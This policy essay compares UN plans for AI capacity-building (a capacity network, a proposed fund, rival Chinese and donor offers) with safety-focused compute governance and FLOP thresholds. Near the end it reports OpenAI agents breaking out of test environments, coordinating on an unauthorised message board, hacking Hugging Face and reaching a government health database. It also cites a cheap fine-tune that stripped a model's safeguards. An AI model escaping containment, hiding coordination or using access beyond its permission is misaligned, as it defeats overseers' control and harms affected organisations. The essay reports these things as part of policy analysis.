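The network has advanced further than the fund. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took the initiative, and by February 2026 institutions from 14 countries had been nominated, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The network launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, counts nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries. The African Union and institutions from 12 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya and Senegal, signed its cooperation framework at the launch. Twelve days later, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres.

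The network is a looser body than the one in recommendation 4. In *AI Capacity-Development*, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), its first German member, describes it as a self-governed network made up mainly of universities, research centres and civil society organisations. Members are meant to pool expertise, compute, data sets, models and training, and each lists what it can provide on an "offer sheet". According to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026), the next steps are shared courses, wider use of open computing and data infrastructure, and academic exchanges.

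The clearest examples so far concern skills. A Saudi centre in the network trained about 6,000 women in AI in a year, towards a goal of 25,000 in three years, though that programme began separately from the network. The German institute plans to help civil society groups in sub-Saharan Africa take part in making AI law, in a ten-month project paid for by Germany's development agency. The network can operate this way before a global fund exists, with each member finding its own money. This works for courses and advice, which cost little to share, but GPUs are more expensive to lend, and the farming team would still need someone to pay for them.

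### Offers from outside the UN

Other donors are already acting separately from the UN. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI. In a 2025 report, the Secretary-General warns that some such announcements have no stated source of funding and that many cover only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing. India offers people from other countries about 10,000 fully funded training places a year, including some on AI courses.

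China's offer is the most ambitious institutionally. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the global South, but mentions no budget or amount of compute.

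The new organisation could compete with the UN for members' attention and money, but China is supporting both. A Chinese diplomat welcomed the UN network at its launch, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), and Fudan University helped to plan the network's secretariat and rules. Brazil and Kazakhstan also belong to the Chinese organisation and have institutions in the UN network. A poor country may gain more by getting help from both than from only one, as long as their equipment and data standards are compatible.

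### Whether voluntary money will come

The Joint SDG Fund is a discouraging precedent. Private donors gave it $83,155 between 2017 and 2024, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. Their donations equalled about 0.04% of the $223 million that UN entities received from the fund over the whole period.

The advisory body replies that companies can contribute in kind and that they, like richer countries, have an interest in doing so. Advanced economies would gain from a broader digital economy and from flows of talent and data (paragraph 143). The Secretary-General's 2025 report adds that companies might offer services at cost, or for less than the market price, in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. This is plausible for compute and training courses, because a cloud company can lend spare capacity cheaply and users who learn on its system may become customers. Companies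 never had much reason to take part in the Joint SDG Fund, which passes cash to UN entities.

But computing credits cannot pay an agronomist's salary or fund a soil survey, and they may tie the recipient to the donor's cloud. Companies also have the least commercial interest in the countries that most need support. The 2025 report describes private support for AI capacity in tier 0 countries as "extremely low to non-existent", and a company looking for future customers will usually prefer a larger and richer market.

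The precedents the Secretary-General cites had firmer backing than goodwill. Unitaid received money from a charge on airline tickets, and the vaccine bonds were backed by legally binding pledges from governments. The AI fund will probably need firm commitments from at least a few governments too.

The United States is unlikely to be among the fund's first donors. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser warned the Security Council against a drift "toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Both objected to international control of AI, not to aid, but neither statement suggests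 much enthusiasm for a UN fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will probably do much of the searching for donors.

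## How this language differs from safety-focused compute governance

The proposed fund and network are based on the view that most countries have too little compute. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI usually worry instead that a few developers have enormous amounts of compute, and that outsiders may know little about what they are training with it. Many of these researchers favour compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or information about it, to steer and regulate AI development.

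*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was an early full statement of safety-focused compute governance. One of its 19 authors, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The paper calls compute "a key enabler" of the recent wave of AI, and its list of inputs (data, algorithms, compute and human talent) is close to the UN's. But it focuses mainly on which of these inputs a government could monitor and restrict.

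### Why compute is easier to control than talent or data

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a good point of control. It is detectable, because AI supercomputers have tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone with a copy of a data set can pass it on for almost nothing. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a single company making most of the world's most advanced AI chips.

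Talent is a worse point of control than compute, because skill is hard to measure and civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do to direct people. Of the UN's three main enablers, compute is therefore the only one regulators can easily track.

The paper describes three uses for this control: visibility, allocation and enforcement. To improve visibility, cloud companies could report very large training runs, or an international registry could record who owns AI chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. Enforcement could include technical limits on how many chips work together, or a rule that several parties must approve a risky run. The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures would be wise.

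### The thresholds in force

The simplest form of compute governance is a training-compute threshold, which applies extra rules to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

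The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of models in this category must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

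The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It is not yet clear how vigorously it will use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

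California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Under both the European and Californian rules, a company may train a model above the threshold if it accepts the duties.

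### Two vocabularies for the same chips

| | AI enablers | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Too little access to AI | Too much unsupervised capability |
| Unit | Access, with no set quantity | FLOP |
| Instrument | A floor that donors help countries reach | A threshold that triggers duties |
| Party addressed | States that lack compute, talent or data | Developers that exceed the threshold |
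| Feared failure | Missed uses of AI | Catastrophic harm |

The floor and the threshold apply at opposite ends of the scale, so a government can support both without contradiction. They would overlap in practice only if UN-supported projects used enough compute to reach the threshold. The UN has never quantified its floor, but two rough calculations give an idea of how far it is from the threshold.

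The first is for a project like the farming adviser. Suppose a university team takes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and trains it further on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a generous amount for a language with little digital text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 7 billion × 20 billion, or 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU threshold is roughly 12,000 times higher. Even if the original training used 15 trillion tokens and counted towards the total, the threshold would still be about 16 times higher.

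The further training would also be cheap. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take about 580 chip-hours and cost around $1,200. Failed attempts would add to this, but recording native speakers and paying agronomists would probably cost far more.

The second calculation is for the $70 million training run by a company in the global South, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence mentions in footnote 37. At the same price and speed, $70 million buys 35 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is five times the EU threshold and half of California's. If the company offered the model in the EU, it would have to meet the duties for systemic risk or contest the presumption.

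This estimate is much less certain, because the advisory body does not name the company or its chips. In a footnote on training costs, Sastry and colleagues assume a price of $5.60 an hour and about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Those figures give about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the run, but if the price were only a third higher, the estimate would fall below the EU threshold.

UN money could also pay for a training run of this size. At $2 a chip-hour, one vulnerable country's equal share of the proposed fund, about $33 million, would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. Spending the whole share on one run would make little sense, and the advisory body has small and medium-sized models in mind. But crossing a fixed threshold gets cheaper as chips improve, so regulators will have to raise it if they want it to cover only the leading developers.

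### What size does not settle

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's specialised model for predicting protein shapes, used less than a hundredth of the compute at the EU threshold. A specialised model that helped design pathogens might need just as little. The 2023 US order tried to address this by setting a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

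Small changes to an existing model can also make it more dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove its safety features, using one GPU and $200. The modified model then answered most requests for harmful information. Work on that scale would not reach any training-compute threshold. UN-supported centres would also offer fine-tuning, which gives them a reason to test models after adapting them, even when the developer has already tested the original.

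AI can also cause harms that are not catastrophic. A rule about FLOP would not help a farmer who got bad advice on pesticides. The AI Act covers some everyday harms through rules on how people use AI, but EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, Xinhua reports.

Efficiency gains also weaken compute thresholds, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, training an equivalent one may take much less now. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as adding more continues to improve performance. On this view, governments can use compute to supervise the leading developers, but they need other defences against capabilities that no longer require much compute.

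### Whether spreading compute weakens oversight

Compute governance is easiest when only a few sites can host a leading training run and only a few governments have to agree on rules. Sastry and colleagues note the concern that coordination will become harder if many states acquire large computing capacity. They add that policymakers might prefer to keep AI chips in countries that can prevent misuse and smuggling. Poorer countries often have weaker state institutions, so this preference would exclude many of the countries the UN wants to help.

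The argument has little force against the floor the advisory body proposes. Fine-tuning a small model does not require a site that could host a leading training run, and a shared centre that rents out chips by the hour can keep records of who uses them. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend excluding small-scale compute from the rules. Their paper also cites the view that wider access in the global South would make AI development more visible and strengthen international coordination. This seems plausible, because governments have more reason to join an oversight system if they benefit from it.

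The argument is stronger against large national clusters, because each one adds a site to inspect and a government to persuade. It also applies, less obviously, to the advisory body's ideas for linking compute. Paragraph 154 suggests research on linking different types of hardware to train models, and box 13 lists the "interlinking of compute" as a possible use of the fund. If this research made it practical to split one large training run across many data centres, large runs would become harder to detect. The body does not discuss this risk, which is probably small for now because a leading model would still need a vast number of chips, wherever they were.

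Concentrating compute in a few hands isn't always safer. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over it could entrench powerful companies or help governments suppress dissent.

### Common ground

"Allocation" in the safety literature includes widening access. Sastry and colleagues call this "positive redistribution", as opposed to "negative redistribution" such as American export controls on chips for China. They doubt that simply sending chips to the global South would work well, because many countries lack the power supply and expertise to run a large data centre. For the short term, they suggest reserving some of the world's existing computing capacity for developers in poorer countries at a subsidised price. The UN network's plan to share idle machines is very similar.

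The advisory body included safety in its plans for the fund. It suggests a "governance stack" (paragraph 161), a shared set of tools for security and safety testing, so that small users would not have to build their own. The farming team could use it to check whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards.

The body also discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members accept nuclear safeguards and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version could offer shared compute to countries that agreed to report large training runs. The body calls the IAEA a useful model for sharing resources but does not make reporting a condition of support from its fund, which is a missed opportunity. Most recipients would have no large runs to report, so the condition would not burden them.

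### The advisory body's view of safety

The 2024 report treats safety as a serious issue, but loss of control is not its main concern. In May 2024, the body asked 348 experts across 68 countries whether harms in 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Of these experts, 74 per cent were worried about inequality and 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Only about 42 per cent were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, and about 38 per cent about unintended interactions between systems. These were the only two areas where the figure was below half.

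Because the poll covered a short time frame, an expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The poll shows what people thought was urgent in 2024, which may differ from what they thought would be worst.

The body concluded that the case for an international agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far" (paragraph 181). It left the question open in case the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Paragraph 207 gives possible grounds for reconsidering:

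- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence"

All of these concern how AI systems behave or what they can do, and none mentions compute. Behaviour is closer to what people fear, and it remains a sound test as training gets more efficient. But regulators can observe a model's behaviour only once it exists, whereas they can estimate its compute before training starts. The body acknowledges in paragraph 206 that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late, and it proposes continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue in response. A compute threshold would complement this by identifying which models to examine first.

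Another difference appears in the body's doubts about the nuclear comparison. The body says in paragraph 201 that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and that AI weapons will be neither. Sastry and colleagues argue that training a leading model is expensive and hard to hide. The two claims are compatible, because a finished model can be cheap to copy and misuse even if training it took a huge data centre. Inspection is therefore most likely to work during training.

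### Frontier risk at the UN in 2026

Safety has since become much more prominent at the UN. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either through human misuse or by acting on its own. The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July and said that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities at the same meeting. He connected safety with access, arguing that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test AI.

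Later that month, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Center on International Cooperation, which cites the UN panel's account, adds that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. The agents were traceable to OpenAI, so the incident did not meet the advisory body's condition about untraceable systems. It arguably met the first condition, which requires only the prospect of systems that nobody can contain.

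On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for ways for states to evaluate them. These proposals, like the advisory body's conditions, are based on a system's capabilities and behaviour rather than its training compute.

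Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, warned the Council against global governance and said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new international structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to "share in the benefits of this technology". This position accepts wider access but rejects international oversight, leaving the supplier to decide who gets access and on what terms.

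Other governments are continuing without American support. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the Group of 20 in 2027. The UN will hold a second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the co-chairs will try to find common ground among all Member States. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) warns that including every country gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.
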